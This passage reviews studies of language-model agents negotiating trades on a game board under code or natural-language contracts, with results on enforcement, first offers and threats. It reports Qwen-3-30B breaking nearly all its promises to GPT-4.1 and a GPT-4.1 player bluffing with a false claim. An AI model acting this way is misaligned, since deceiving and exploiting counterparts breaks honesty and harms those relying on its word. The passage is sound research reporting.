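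- A code contract for squares lists which steps each player will pay for. The game makes the payments automatically, and a player that can't pay scores zero.
- A contract in words covers the same kind of deal, but consists of the negotiation itself. A judge model rereads the conversation at every move to decide whether the deal covers it.
- A code contract for points transfers up to 20 points from one player to the other when a player reaches the goal.

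| | Both players finish | Joint score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 60% | 77% |
| Squares, in code | 79% | 89% |
| Squares, in words | 57% | 75% |
| Points, in code | 62% | 78% |

The contract in words did worst on boards where neither player could finish alone. Both players finished in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the code contract for squares. Most deals under either contract were slightly too small for both players to finish. Under the code contract, players usually noticed this and kept trading. Under the contract in words, they proposed about half as many further trades, and when they turned one down they nearly always gave the contract as a reason. Vague terms and bad enforcement probably don't explain the gap, since the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares and the judge made only 3 errors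 in 1,155 approved moves.

Enforcement mattered most when one player couldn't be trusted. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other's help. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its steps, then kept only 6 of its 102 promises. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With the code contract for squares, the averages rose to 65.2 for Qwen and 48.5 for GPT-4.1. Both gained because Qwen could not break its promises, much as Schelling's kidnapper and prisoner would both have gained from a binding promise.

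### Does the side that opens get more?

Red always made the first proposal in these negotiations. Under the points contract, it got about 60% of the negotiated points, even on boards that gave neither player an advantage. The split was close to equal under the code contract for squares.

A 60% share of the promised transfers adds little to a player's score. If the two transfers total 20 points, for example, Red receives 12 and gives 8, for a net gain of 4, while a player that takes the shortest route and trades evenly scores 70. Wyse and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and Haiku-4.5 play each other on the boards where each needed the other, and the models took turns opening. Opening did not raise either model's final score under the points contract.

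| Average final score, points contract | When it opens | When the other opens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Haiku-4.5 | 58.2 | 62.4 |

Each average comes from only 20 boards, so the small differences may be due to chance. Still, the averages suggest that a better share in the contract doesn't necessarily lead to a better result in the game.

The form of the contract also affected whether Red used its stronger position on the boards that only it could finish alone. Blue would score nothing there without help, so a self-interested Blue should accept even the largest transfer allowed, 20 points. GPT-4.1 in Red's position negotiated a net 12.9 points when each side could see the other's position and chips, and 5.1 when neither could. But under the code contract for squares, 49% of deals on these boards gave both players the same number of squares, and Red scored no better than without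 a contract. A number of points is easier to negotiate than a set of squares, and Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to work out which squares would be worth asking for.

Threats followed a similar pattern. When Red presented an offer as final on these boards, it averaged a net 7.4 points. Its threat to walk away was credible because it could finish alone and lose little. However, the result is only a correlation, and another language model labeled which messages were ultimatums.

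An empty threat could also work. In one published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, on a board where neither player could reach the goal without trading, Blue claimed that it could and threatened to do so. Red's instructions listed Blue's chips and the chips Blue's best route required, which was enough to show that the claim was false. Red agreed with the claim anyway and added a green chip to its offer. Full information about the other side protects a bargainer only if the bargainer uses it to check claims.

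Wyse and colleagues note that their players meet only once, on a small board, and mostly face copies of themselves. The models in their experiments and in the two programming studies date from 2025, and newer ones may calculate better or bluff more.

Making the first offer is also different from committing first. Blue can counter Red's opening proposal, and neither agent is bound until both accept a contract. The 60% share is therefore evidence about the effect of a first offer, and doesn't show what would happen if Red could irrevocably claim 60 of 100 points before Blue replied.

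None of these five studies compares sequential commitments with simultaneous ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents submit their programs simultaneously in each stage, Glass's strategies are all fixed before play, and Zhu and colleagues' agents decide at the same moment whether to commit. Only Lin and colleagues have one agent write its program after reading the other's finished program, but their agents share every payoff, so neither could gain from going first.
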